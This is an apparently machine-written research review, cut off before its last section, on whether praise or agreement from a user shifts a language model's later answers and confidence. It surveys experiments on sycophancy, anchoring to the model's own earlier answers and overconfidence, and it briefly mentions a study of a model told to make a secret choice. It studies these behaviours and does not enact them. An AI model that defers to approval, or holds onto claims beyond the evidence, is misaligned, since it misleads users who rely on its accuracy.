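# Does praising an AI model during a conversation change its later answers?

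## What praise is, and five ways it could change a later answer

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a neural network that produces text piece by piece, choosing each piece based on the text before it. When a user writes "that was a convincing argument", the compliment becomes part of the text the model processes before producing each later answer. Researchers have often tested what a model does when a user objects to its answer or insists on a wrong one, but they have tested approval much less. Approval still matters for accuracy, because people sometimes praise wrong answers and then build on them in the rest of the conversation.

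Suppose a user asks why a medieval port lost its trade. The model answers that the harbour silted up, which is plausible but doubtful. The user replies, "Your idea about the silting is convincing," and then asks why the next port along the coast declined too. The model might repeat the silting claim, express more confidence in it, or use it to explain the second port. It might have done the same without the compliment.

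### How a chat model reads a conversation

A conversation is a series of turns, each a single message from the user or the model. The context is all the text the model reads before it writes its next answer, including its own earlier answers. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the developer's program sends the full conversation with every request. A newer option lets Anthropic's servers keep the conversation for a few minutes, so that the program sends only the new messages. The guide adds that the earlier "assistant" messages need not come from Claude. Developers can write them, and experimenters do so to plant an answer in the conversation history.

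The model's weights, the numbers set during training, normally stay the same throughout the conversation. As a result, an AI agent that solves a difficult request today starts from zero when it gets the same request tomorrow, as Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) describe in *Learning on the Job*. They propose a store of written notes that the agent can search later, a version of which their company makes, so even there the feedback returns as text. Some research models are exceptions. Jiajun Fan and colleagues built one that can adjust its own weights, which Downes (2026) discusses in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a commentary on their November 2026 paper of the same name.

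A model can still learn temporarily while its weights stay fixed. In-context learning is a change in behaviour caused by examples in the context. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) showed that, for a basic building block of these models, reading a context is mathematically equivalent to running without the context on slightly altered weights. The alteration lasts only while the text is in the context.

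*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers showed a model ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly. With no choice written in the transcript, the model's later answers spread across all ten. When the researchers wrote a particular choice into the context and labelled it secret, that choice received about 99.9% of the answer probability. Likewise, a compliment can affect later answers only through its words in the transcript. Those words may be lost in a long session, because some products summarise or cut early turns when the context fills up.

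### What users say when they approve

Approving messages differ considerably in the information they give a model about whether its answer is true, but studies of chat logs tend to group them together. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) put "thank you", "great!" and "that's correct" into a single category of positive feedback, which made up only 9 of the 101 pieces of feedback they marked by hand. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) left out positive feedback.

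"Thanks" says very little about whether an answer is true, because people thank for effort and out of habit. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) accordingly instructs a scoring model to treat thanks for the effort, rather than the result, as no clear verdict. "That's correct" is an agreement message, which states that the earlier answer is right without adding warmth or a compliment. It directly addresses whether the answer is true, but how reliable it is depends on how well the user knows the subject.

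Praise is a message that approves of an earlier answer or of the model. "Your idea is convincing" praises an answer. It means the argument persuaded someone, but false arguments can persuade people too. "You are brilliant" praises the model in general and gives almost no information about the topic under discussion. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes praise of a person, a process and an outcome. The paper studies models that praise users rather than users who praise models, but its categories apply to both. It also separates praise from agreement, since someone can compliment a person while disagreeing with them.

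"Great, now build on it" is harder to classify. It suggests that the user accepts the answer enough to rely on it, and the scoring instructions in *Learning through Discernment* count building on a result as acceptance, worth 80 points out of 100. But it is also a request, so a model that uses the silting claim in its next answer may just be doing what the user asked.

Users also praise models for reasons unrelated to accuracy, so how strongly praise suggests that an answer was right depends on who gives it. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that users praised models for not refusing improper requests and sometimes used praise to coax a model into harmful tasks. The requests that led to praise were of lower average quality than a random sample in one of their two collections of conversations, and of higher average quality in the other.

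### How much praise should count

Some change after praise may be perfectly reasonable. What needs a name is the excess. A distortion is a change in an answer, or in the confidence behind it, that is larger than the information in the user's message justifies. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, supplies the measure. Write T for "the silting claim is true" and M for the user's message:

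P(T | M) = P(M | T) × P(T) ÷ [P(M | T) × P(T) + P(M | not T) × (1 − P(T))]

P(T) is the confidence in the claim before the message, and P(T | M) is the confidence that the message warrants. For a given P(T), P(T | M) depends only on how much more likely the message is when the claim is true than when it is false.

Suppose the model is 70% sure of the silting claim, and a user who judges such claims correctly 60% of the time says "that's correct". This user would say so in 60% of cases if the claim were true and in 40% if it were false, so the formula gives a new probability of 0.42 ÷ (0.42 + 0.12), or about 78%. If the praise comes from a user who praises 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, the new probability is 0.63 ÷ (0.63 + 0.24), or about 72%.

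| The user's message | Chance of it if the claim is true | Chance of it if the claim is false | Warranted confidence, starting from 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "That's correct", from a user who is right 60% of the time | 60% | 40% | 78% |
| Praise from the generous user | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| No praise from the generous user | 10% | 20% | 54% |
| Praise from a user who praises everything | 100% | 100% | 70% |

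If the generous user's compliment raised the model's confidence from 70% to 85%, about 13 of those 15 points would be distortion. Silence from the same user should lower the model's confidence much more than praise should raise it. Repeated praise should not raise it further unless the user has judged the answer again. Counting three statements of "that's correct" as three independent judgments would raise the model's confidence to 89%, although the user has given only one opinion.

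Praise is also not independent evidence that an answer is right when the model's own argument persuaded the user. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) treats the reverse case, in which a chatbot produces examples to fit a user's hypothesis and the user then counts them as independent support. That reasoning is circular because the examples came from the hypothesis. Praise from a user who knew nothing about the port before reading the model's answer is circular in the same way, since it mostly measures how persuasive the answer was.

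Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) turned the Bayesian standard into a working test in *BASIL*. They ask a model for its prior confidence and for the chance of the evidence under each hypothesis, compute the confidence that follows, and compare it with the confidence the model gives. The test checks only whether the model's own numbers are consistent, so it needs no answer key. They repeat it with no opinion in the prompt, with an unnamed third party's opinion, and with the user's, to show any extra movement towards the user's view. Their experiments concern opinions rather than compliments, but the method would need little change to test praise.

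The formula is a standard for judging an update. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, point out that usually nobody knows the exact figures in a natural conversation, and that models often depart from Bayesian reasoning. They also argue for judging an update by the support available at the time, not by whether the answer turns out to be right. By that standard, a model that raises its confidence to 95% because of a compliment has updated wrongly, even if the harbour did silt up.

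Sycophancy, anchoring and over-commitment are related but distinct. In this report, sycophancy means agreeing with, deferring to or flattering a user beyond what the facts support. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts, and found near-unanimous agreement that sycophancy is a significant problem but wide disagreement about which behaviours count. Anchoring is the pull of an earlier value or answer on a later judgement, and it can happen even when no one has expressed approval. Over-commitment is keeping or repeating an earlier claim with more confidence than the evidence supports, whatever the cause.

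The usual tests of sycophancy count how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees. After praise, the user and model already agree, so a sycophantic answer looks like consistency, and a test that counts changed answers will miss it.

### The comparisons an experiment needs

To find the effect of the compliment about silting, an experimenter has to run the same conversation several times and change only the user's reaction. In the basic comparison, the user gives a neutral reply, such as "OK", instead of the compliment, then asks the same question about the second port. In *Learning through Discernment*, another model plays the user. In some conversations it is told to praise or thank the assistant warmly, and in others it is told neither to praise nor to complain.

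The next kind of praise is bare agreement, which keeps the endorsement but removes the warmth. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) used "Yes, that's correct", followed by a request to answer again. It separates agreeing or objecting from stating an answer, right or wrong, in the user's message. The port example mixes the two, because "Your idea about the silting is convincing" repeats part of the claim, and the word "silting" might have an effect of its own. Saying "That was convincing" instead avoids this problem.

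Praise of something else, such as the answer's clear layout or a recipe from earlier in the conversation, is still warm but doesn't endorse the explanation. An objection without an alternative, such as Tran's "I think that's wrong", shows whether the model's answer can change at all. If the model gives the silting explanation for the second port after praise, after "OK" and after an objection, the praise probably had little effect.

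The last comparison hides the earlier answer from the model. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) did this by replacing the model's earlier replies with a placeholder and keeping the user's messages. The placeholder can cause problems. In the video-question experiments of *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), replacing earlier replies with "Noted." improved four of six models, but one model began answering "Noted." to questions, doing so on 2,126 of 3,218. Praise also reads oddly when the answer it refers to is hidden. A cleaner design therefore tests warm and neutral user replies, each with the answer visible and hidden, and checks whether praise makes more difference when the answer is visible.

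### Five possible mechanisms

A model might treat praise for a claim as evidence that the claim is true. If so, the effect should grow with the user's apparent competence, and a harbour engineer's compliment should have a larger effect than a schoolchild's. Simple agreement should work at least as well as warm praise. The effect should also be limited to the silting claim and whatever follows from it, so praise for a recipe should not change the model's answers about silting.

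Shapira and colleagues offer the closest support for this account. They gave four frontier models multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, added a claim in favour of a wrong option, and varied its source. The models chose the wrong option more often when the source's stated accuracy was higher, and apparently credible outside sources influenced them far more than the user did. In two smaller models, the researchers then zeroed 1,000 weights selected for their role in sycophancy, which also made the models less responsive to reliable sources. So deference to a user seems to rely on some of the same weights as ordinary learning from evidence. But these results concern users who assert a wrong answer, and a user who gives a compliment asserts much less.

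Praise could instead act as a reward. The model would read its earlier answer alongside the approval and produce more of whatever was approved. Experimenters have looked for this effect using explicit scores in the prompt, and call it in-context reinforcement learning. A reward would strengthen a way of answering, not necessarily a belief about the subject. If the praised answer was short, confident and focused on a single cause, later answers should be the same, even on an unrelated subject. A bare "10/10" should work as well as a warm sentence. One compliment should have little effect, because it doesn't show which feature of the answer was approved. A series of answers, some praised and some not, should have more.

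The model could also infer from a compliment what the user likes to hear. A user who compliments the silting theory, for example, would then get more of it. If this is the cause, the effect should shrink when only someone else will read the answer. Shapira and colleagues tested this with users' false beliefs. They told the model in one condition that the user would see its answer, and in the other that only an independent grader would. The false belief influenced the answers about equally in both. This is evidence against a wish to please as the main cause of factual deference, but it is weaker evidence about praise. In both conditions, the researchers also told the model that its score depended only on factual correctness, which may have discouraged flattery throughout. They also didn't find consistent evidence that factual deference shares a mechanism with excessive praise of users' work.

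A model may also respond to warm text with more warm text. If praise is a cue to the tone of the conversation, a compliment about the recipe should have as much effect as one about the silting, and the wording should change (more enthusiasm, fewer hedges) before the substance does. Models do pick up the language around them. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) reports a measure of how much of a reply's vocabulary is new to the conversation. In one collection of everyday dialogues, it was 0.73 for a chat-trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 0.76 for human replies, so the model reused slightly more words. Reusing words does not show that a model would also adopt a false claim, but fewer hedges would matter to any study that judges confidence by wording.

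The remaining possibility is that praise has no effect, and the model repeats its earlier claim simply because the claim is in the context. The silting explanation would then appear in the answer about the second port just as often after "OK" as after a compliment, and less often if the experimenter hid the first answer. This should be the starting assumption, because models follow their own earlier output without any encouragement. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* reports that once a randomly sampled choice was in the history, the model's later preference followed it in about 99% of cases. Huang and colleagues describe a user who asked for code to plot data with one method and then with another. The model carried over a setting that belonged only to the first method, which introduced a bug.

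Several of these mechanisms could work at the same time. A study that compares praise only with an objection cannot separate any of them, because the objection may have changed the answer.

### When the praised idea was the user's own

Users sometimes credit the model with an idea that was their own. Suppose the user suggested the silting in the first message, the model elaborated on it, and the user then writes, "Your silting idea is brilliant." The compliment adds almost no evidence that the idea is true, since the context already showed that the user found it plausible. But the transcript now seems to contain two supporters, a model that proposed the idea and a user who came to approve of it, even though the user was the only one.

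Wrongly crediting the model with an idea could also make the model more confident in it. Choice-supportive bias is a model's higher confidence in an answer merely because it can see that it gave that answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), this bias nearly disappeared when researchers told the model that the visible answer had come from a different model. If attributing an answer to another model can remove the bias, saying "your idea" might conceivably create it. An experimenter could test this by repeating the conversation and changing only "your idea" to "my idea" in the compliment.

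Whether the false credit works should depend on how well the model keeps track of who wrote what. The context normally marks each message as the user's or the model's, but models may not use those marks reliably. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) examines this with word pairs. The user either supplies both words for the model to repeat, or supplies one and leaves the model to invent the other. The paper's concern is that a model could mistake its own errors for facts from the user. In the port case, the model would make the opposite mistake and take a user's guess for its own conclusion.

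## What happens when the user says the answer is correct

The closest controlled test of approval comes from *Not One Belief*. Tran asks a model a question, keeps its first answer fixed, and varies only the user's next message, which either agrees, asks again, objects, or states an answer. The model then answers the same question again. None of the messages contains a compliment, so the experiment tests the effect of agreement rather than warm praise.

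### How the answers changed

The main results come from testing Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available chat model with 7 billion parameters, on 200 short-answer quiz questions from TriviaQA. The model first got 119 right and 81 wrong. Tran made it always choose the most probable next piece of text, so randomness had almost no effect on the second answers.

| The user's second message | Wrong answers that became right (of 81) | Right answers that became wrong (of 119) |
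| --- | --- | --- |
| Re-ask, with an instruction to keep the answer unless sure it was wrong | 0 | 5 |
| Bare re-ask: "Again, briefly" | 4 | 12 |
| Agreement: "Yes, that's correct", with a request to answer again | 2 | 8 |
| Emphatic agreement that repeats the model's answer | 0 | 2 |
| Objection without an alternative: "I think that's wrong" | 12 | 71 |
| A wrong answer, without an objection | 1 | 77 |
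| A wrong answer, with an objection | 0 | 30 |
| The right answer, without an objection | 57 | 10 |
| The right answer, with an objection | 65 | 15 |

The model mostly followed whatever answer the user's message contained. When the message stated the right answer, the model corrected 57 errors, and adding an objection raised that only to 65. A wrong answer did more damage on its own than with an objection. When the message objected without offering an alternative, the model dropped 71 right answers and corrected only 12 wrong ones. Tran also tried 27 everyday rewordings of the messages. On average, 2.6% of answers went from wrong to right when the message named no answer, and 27.5% did when it named the right one.

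Agreement changed very little. After the user agreed, 79 of the 81 wrong answers stayed wrong, compared with all 81 after the main re-ask. That re-ask isn't a neutral comparison, because it included the instruction "Do not change your answer unless you are sure you were wrong." The bare "Again, briefly" is a better baseline. The model lost 12 right answers after it, 8 after agreement and 2 after emphatic agreement. The difference between 12 and 8 is too small to mean much, but the drop to 2 suggests that emphatic agreement helped the model keep its right answers. The emphasis may not have been the cause, because that message also repeated the model's answer, and messages that stated an answer had large effects throughout the experiment.

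### Four measures of confidence

Agreement might leave an answer unchanged and still make the model surer of it. Tran therefore tracked four quantities that researchers commonly call confidence, all on a scale from 0 to 1:

- Stated confidence is the number the model gives when the prompt asks how sure it is.
- Sequence likelihood is the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer, averaged so that long and short answers are comparable.
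- The probe is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. Tran trained it to tell right first answers from wrong ones, then froze it and applied it to the second answers.
- P(True) comes from showing the model its own answer, asking whether it is true or false, and reading the probability it gives to "true".

The average changes from the first answer to the second, again for Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, were as follows.

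| The user's second message | Stated confidence | Sequence likelihood | Probe | P(True) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Re-ask, with the instruction to keep the answer | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.007 |
| Agreement | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.002 |
| Wrong answer, with an objection | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.258 |
| Right answer, with an objection | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | −0.003 |

The measures give different results because they track different things. Sequence likelihood tends to rise when a model repeats itself, whether or not the answer is true. P(True) hardly changed unless the user proposed a competing wrong answer, and it fell by about 0.85 when the model replaced a right answer with that one. When the model kept a wrong answer after being asked again, the probe score rose by 0.38 and P(True) by only 0.012. The probe score also rose when the model switched to the right answer.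 Tran concludes that in this model the probe tracks whichever answer the model currently holds, even though it was trained to predict correctness.

Stated confidence, the measure a user would see, was the least useful here. In one comparison, it was higher for a right first answer than for a wrong one only about 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For the other three measures, the figure was about 85%. Tran attributes the fall in stated confidence mainly to the extra turn. But "Again, briefly" also added a turn and lowered stated confidence by only 0.01, so the number of turns can't be the whole explanation.

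Agreement and the main re-ask changed all four measures almost identically, which counts against a special effect of approval. If the model had treated "that's correct" as evidence, P(True) should have risen more after agreement than after the re-ask, but it rose slightly less. Without a re-ask for comparison, a study that measured only sequence likelihood could have reported that agreement makes a model more confident, while a study of stated confidence could have reported the opposite.

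### Which results hold in other models

Tran tested eight openly available models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on several sets of questions and discarded some runs with cut-off or unreadable output. In every full-size run that he kept, objecting and giving the right answer corrected at least four times as many errors as either re-asking or agreeing did. The narrowest margin on TriviaQA was in Llama-3-8B, where giving the right answer corrected 48 errors, agreeing 11 and re-asking 8. On another question set, agreeing corrected 10 errors in that model and re-asking 11. Neither result suggests that agreement makes a model more likely to keep an error than re-asking does.

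The confidence results are much less general. Qwen2.5-7B was the only model whose stated confidence fell after all four main messages on every question set. In Microsoft's Phi-4, it rose after all four. Another problem is that the original analysis tested the probe on the same questions used to train it. When Tran repeated the analysis on new questions, wrong answers that stayed the same when the question was asked again still produced a clear rise in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, but the result did not hold in the other models.

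One model, Qwen2.5-14B, shows a faint sign that agreement has an effect. Its stated confidence rose by 0.044 after agreement, an exception to the pattern of falls. On unseen questions, the probe's score for surviving errors rose by 0.117 after agreement and fell by 0.100 after the re-ask. In Llama-3-8B, the probe's score rose less after agreement (0.119) than after the re-ask (0.201). Tran also devised this check after seeing the earlier results. Because the effect appears in one model and reverses in another, these results are a reason to run the experiment on larger models, but not evidence that approval has an effect.

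Larger models may well behave differently. Dunlap, Parent and Widenhorn (2026), in *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals*, planted an invented first answer in the conversation history and had the user dispute it with a different answer. One problem asked how fast a basketball would be moving at the bottom of a ramp, with three options. The researchers ran every pairing of planted answer and rebuttal ten times, for 60 runs per model. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, spread its final choices almost evenly over the three options. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting chose the most expert answer all 60 times, regardless of the planted answer or the rebuttal. The study used only two physics problems and never had the user agree with the planted answer, but it shows that the influence of stated answers on small models does not always extend to stronger ones.

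### Errors that survive a second attempt

Tran then tried to correct the 81 TriviaQA answers that were still wrong after the re-ask. Asking again up to the fifth turn fixed two, and continuing to the tenth turn fixed three. Starting a fresh chat fixed none. When the user told the model it could abstain, it abstained on 94% of these questions and got the rest wrong. It also abstained on 62% of the questions it had been getting right, so its abstentions were a poor way to tell wrong answers from correct ones.

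Supplying the right answer corrected between 75% and 95% of the errors, depending on the wording. Hedged wording worked about as well, at 79%. Tran also tested a situation closer to normal use by inserting a sentence retrieved from reference documents. Across four models, a sentence that contained the answer corrected 67–76% of the errors, and one that didn't corrected 2–12%. In one of the models, irrelevant sentences reduced accuracy from 100% to 30% on questions it had been answering correctly.

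This part of the work has stronger support than the rest because Tran set the methods and a 15% success threshold before running two replications. In those replications, no method without a stated answer reached the threshold under the planned scoring, in models of up to 32 billion parameters. Under an alternative scoring, one method reached exactly 15% in Llama-3-8B.

The fresh-chat result is weaker evidence than it seems. A fresh chat contains only the original question, and the model always chose its most probable text, so it was almost certain to give the original answer again. The result does show that the model makes these errors even when the conversation contains no approval and no earlier answer.

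A model may repeat a wrong answer after the user says "that's correct," but it may also do so when the user neutrally asks it to answer again, so the repetition is not evidence that approval caused it. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) reports that replaying a model's own answer made the model less likely to change it in response to a bare note of correction, whether the answer was right or wrong. In practice, approval may matter more for its effect on the user, because someone who believes the answer is right has no reason to look up the information that would correct it.

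### Two more tests of "that's correct"

A chemistry experiment gives a more precise estimate of the effect of telling a model it is correct. Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict the product of a chemical reaction. They then showed the model its answers to 5,000 test reactions and told it that each was correct, whether or not it was. For comparison, they used a neutral request to review the answer. They repeated each test eight times and ran it after each of three training stages.

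The model changed its answers less often when the user said they were correct. After the first training stage, it dropped 2.5% of its right answers, compared with 5.7% after the neutral review. It also corrected slightly fewer of its wrong answers, 0.9% compared with 1.3%. The extra right answers it kept outnumbered the corrections it missed, so overall accuracy rose by 0.66 percentage points, and by 0.47 and 0.36 points after the later stages. Telling the model it was wrong lowered accuracy by 3.7 to 9.2 points.

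These small gains are statistically reliable, so agreement did make this model more likely to keep its answers, right or wrong, than a request to review them did. But part of the difference may arise because a review request implies that something may need changing. The effect of agreement is also small compared with the effect of seeing the earlier answer at all. When Aneesh and colleagues drew new answers from scratch, with normal random variation, 17.2% of the wrong answers became right and 41.8% of the right ones became wrong. Far fewer changed when the model could see its earlier answer, even when it was given a neutral request to review it.

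Repeated agreement might have an effect that a single message cannot. Tu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement*, had two OpenAI reasoning models, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini, attempt the same problem for 20 rounds. In one condition, the researchers told the model after every attempt that its answer was correct. In another, they told it every time that its answer was incorrect, and in a third, the model gave itself feedback. They recorded accuracy in the best of the 20 rounds, averaged over three runs.

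| Test and model | Always told "correct" | Always told "incorrect" | Own feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), GPT-5 mini | 90.0% | 91.7% | 93.3% |
| AIME 2025, o4-mini | 73.3% | 83.3% | 91.1% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), GPT-5 mini | 79.3% | 79.3% | 79.9% |
| GPQA Diamond, o4-mini | 75.8% | 72.7% | 78.8% |

Tu and colleagues suggest that constant approval makes models overconfident, so they accept their first answers without checking them. The o4-mini result in mathematics fits that explanation, but in science the same model did better with constant approval than with constant rejection. The mathematics test has only 30 problems, so the ten-point gap is about three problems. Taking the best round may also favour rejection, because answers that change more often have more chances of producing an unusually good round. The experiment measured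 accuracy, not confidence, and the comparison had no neutral request to try again. The experiment shows that models can fail to improve under constant approval, but not that approval is the cause.

### Confidence over several turns

A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Researchers have begun to measure calibration over whole conversations, but they have mostly studied hints, arguments and objections. For *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote eight kinds of follow-up message, all critical, ranging from "Are you certain about that?" to an insult. After one such message, the average gap between confidence and accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B grew by 10 to 20 percentage points on three question sets. They measured confidence by sequence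 likelihood, which in Tran's experiment also rose when a model merely repeated itself.

A model's confidence can rise without the user's approval, as an example from the same study shows. The model named Henry IV as the first monarch of the House of Lancaster, and the user objected twice, the second time calling the answer stupid. As the model repeated its answer, the confidence score from the researchers' correction method rose from 0.65 to 0.69 and then 0.75. This may be reasonable, because surviving an objection can be a sign that an answer is right. Confidence can also rise without such a reason. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), models debating each other raised their average stated chance of winning from 73% to 83%, although two opponents' chances of winning cannot add up to more than 100%.

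Neutral follow-ups are the best available baseline for supportive ones, and they don't generally raise a model's stated confidence. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, asked three recent models to elaborate on their answers over five turns, with messages such as "Can you elaborate on that in more detail?" Stated confidence fell by about 3 percentage points in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and barely changed in GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of Claude's drop came from open-ended questions, where its confidence fell from about 87% to 78%. On factual questions, all three models started so close to 100% that their confidence could hardly rise. With only 15 questions per model, the study could easily have missed a small effect.

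*Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) compared dialogues that gave information turn by turn with summaries that gave it all at once. Accuracy was similar, but the confidence measures behaved very differently. Studies of supportive messages should therefore compare them with neutral messages in conversations of the same length. None of these four studies includes a condition in which the user simply approves, so they offer no direct evidence on whether repeated support makes a model overconfident.

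### Praise followed by a different question

All the tests of agreement described so far repeated the original question after the user approved the answer. In the port example, that would mean approving the silting explanation and then asking again why the first port declined. The more worrying possibility is that the model applies the same explanation to the second port. Tran's quiz questions are a poor test of this because a short factual answer contains little that the model could reuse in a later answer. He also did not test long-form reasoning, coding or logged conversations with real users.

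No published experiment appears to have had a user praise one answer and then ask a different question, with a neutral reply as the comparison. Two studies come close. *CoMMET* (2026) tests whether models can follow what people in a story think and know. After a wrong answer, the user says "Your answer is wrong" and asks the next question. In one example, GPT-4o then answered correctly that someone had chosen a striped hat because it was next to a mirror. When the feedback instead described what happened in the story, GPT-4o guessed that he had liked the hat better. Telling a model that an answer is right or wrong may therefore affect its next answer, but the feedback here was negative and both questions were about the same story.

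*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* includes a version of its word-pair task in which each new item comes with a report marking parts of the model's previous response as correct or incorrect. The prompt includes an instruction to use these reports to improve. Because the reports reflect how well the model did, they give it information about the task as well as approval. To isolate the effect of approval, an experimenter would have to give the "correct" verdict at random and remove the instruction to learn from it.

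## How strongly the model's own earlier answer holds it

Tran's agreement messages always followed an answer the model could still see, so his results can't show how much of its consistency came from seeing that answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, measured how much an earlier answer influences a model by hiding the answer from the model that gave it.

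### Showing and hiding the first answer

The researchers asked a model which of two latitudes belonged to a city. For Ban Pa Sak, for example, the options were 16.8 and 25.3. They made the wrong option by adding or subtracting half the true value, which kept accuracy near 75%. A second prompt then repeated the exchange, reported advice from another model, and asked for a final answer. The researchers varied three things in this prompt:

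- It either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx".
- The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it, or was blank.
- The adviser's stated accuracy ranged from 50% to 100% in steps of ten.

This gave 36 versions of the prompt. The main model, Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, answered 2,000 questions in each. The researchers invented the adviser, its answers and its accuracy.

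Asking people how sure they are leaves them with a memory of what they said, which may affect their next answer. Kumaran and colleagues avoided this problem by reading confidence from the model's internal scores. Before a model writes "a" or "b" after "My answer is:", it computes a score for each option. Software can record these scores without adding anything to the conversation. When "xx" replaced the first answer, the second prompt therefore contained no trace of the choice or of the confidence behind it. The researchers turned the scores for the two options, written here as A and B, into a confidence between 0 and 1:

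confidence in a = exp(A/τ) ÷ [exp(A/τ) + exp(B/τ)]

The constant τ makes the raw scores less extreme. On 40,000 separate questions, a value of 3.3 brought Gemma's confidence closest to its accuracy. With that value, a difference of 3.3 between the scores means 73% confidence instead of the uncorrected 96%. The researchers always tracked confidence in the first answer, even if the model finally chose the other option.

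Across all the advice conditions, Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. Seeing the answer raised its confidence by 0.21. This is the choice-supportive bias. It is clearest when the advice was blank, because the prompt then gave Gemma no new information about the city. Gemma never changed a visible answer in that condition, while the averages imply that it changed a hidden one about 12% of the time.

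The extra confidence was unjustified. When the advice was blank, Gemma's final confidence differed from the ideal by only 0.001 on average if its earlier answer was hidden, but was 0.21 too high if the answer was visible. Gemma over-committed to its visible answer even though no one had approved of it.

Three other models showed the same bias, to different degrees.

| Model | Fall in answer changes when the answer was visible | Rise in confidence | Changed a hidden answer after opposing advice | Changed a visible answer after opposing advice |
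| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.4 points | 0.21 | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.7 points | 0.18 | 73.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 points | 0.14 | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| o1-preview | 24.5 points | Not measured | 81.8% | 36.2% |

When the advice was blank, GPT-4o changed only 0.7% of its earlier answers if it could see them, compared with 35.2% if they were hidden. But when the advice opposed its earlier answers, it changed 83.8% of those it could see, almost as many as when they were hidden.

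These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The researchers could not measure o1-preview's confidence because OpenAI did not provide its scores. They also tried a small DeepSeek model, but it changed its answer more often after advice that agreed with that answer (47.2%) than after advice that opposed it (33.7%). They concluded that the model could not follow advice in this task and did not analyse it further.

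### Agreeing advice and the confidence ceiling

Each prompt gave the adviser's accuracy, so Kumaran and colleagues could use Bayes' rule to calculate how much the model's confidence should change. If a model is 75% confident and the adviser is right 70% of the time, agreement should raise the model's confidence to about 88%, and disagreement should lower it to about 56%.

When the first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence moved about 1.1 times as far as it should have after agreeing advice, and about 2.6 times as far after opposing advice. If those average ratios applied to the example, the model's confidence would go to 89% after agreement and 26% after disagreement. When the answer was visible, opposing advice still had about twice the weight it should have had, after correcting for the boost from seeing the answer.

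Gemma gave weight even to advice that was no better than a coin toss. When an adviser with 50% accuracy on two-option questions disagreed with Gemma's hidden answer, Gemma usually switched unless its confidence in that answer was above 77%. For advisers with 60% and 70% accuracy, the thresholds were 92% and 96%. An ideal Bayesian would keep any answer held with more than 60% or 70% confidence, respectively.

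If a user's approval works like agreeing advice, these results suggest that a model will weigh it almost correctly and overreact mainly to objections. Kumaran and colleagues found no confirmation bias, meaning that models did not give extra weight to information that supported their earlier choice. They note that simple sycophancy would lead a model to give too much weight to agreement as well as disagreement.

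However, the figure of 1.1 comes from trials in which the model's earlier answer was hidden, whereas in an ordinary chat it is visible. When the answer was visible, Gemma's confidence was already close to its maximum, so agreeing advice could hardly raise it. After such advice, confidence was above 0.9 in most cases. In the researchers' analysis, agreeing advice added 0.17 to confidence when the answer was hidden but only 0.01 when it was visible. Because of this ceiling effect, the experiment can't show whether agreement strengthens the choice-supportive bias.

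The ceiling also makes the overconfidence results look odd. When its earlier answer was visible, Gemma was overconfident by 0.21 after blank advice and by only 0.09 after agreeing advice. Agreement justified more confidence, but Gemma's confidence was already so high that it could hardly rise, so its overconfidence shrank without the model becoming more cautious.

Harder questions should have left more room for Gemma's confidence to rise, and Gemma got only 40.5% right on four-option questions from SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. The researchers fitted a statistical model to its confidence on these questions. Seeing the earlier answer raised confidence by about 1.4 in log-odds, a scale with no upper limit. Agreement from a supposedly perfect adviser added 1.66 when the answer was hidden and 0.46 when it was visible. The 0.46 is about a third of the increase from seeing the answer. Part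 of the difference between 1.66 and 0.46 may still arise because confidence in a visible answer was already high and had less room to rise.

The prompt presented the adviser as another model trained on the same data, not as a user, and gave its accuracy as a number. A user's approval could have a different effect, because a user who says "that was convincing" gives no accuracy figure and because developers train chat models partly on people's preferences.

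### Copying or commitment

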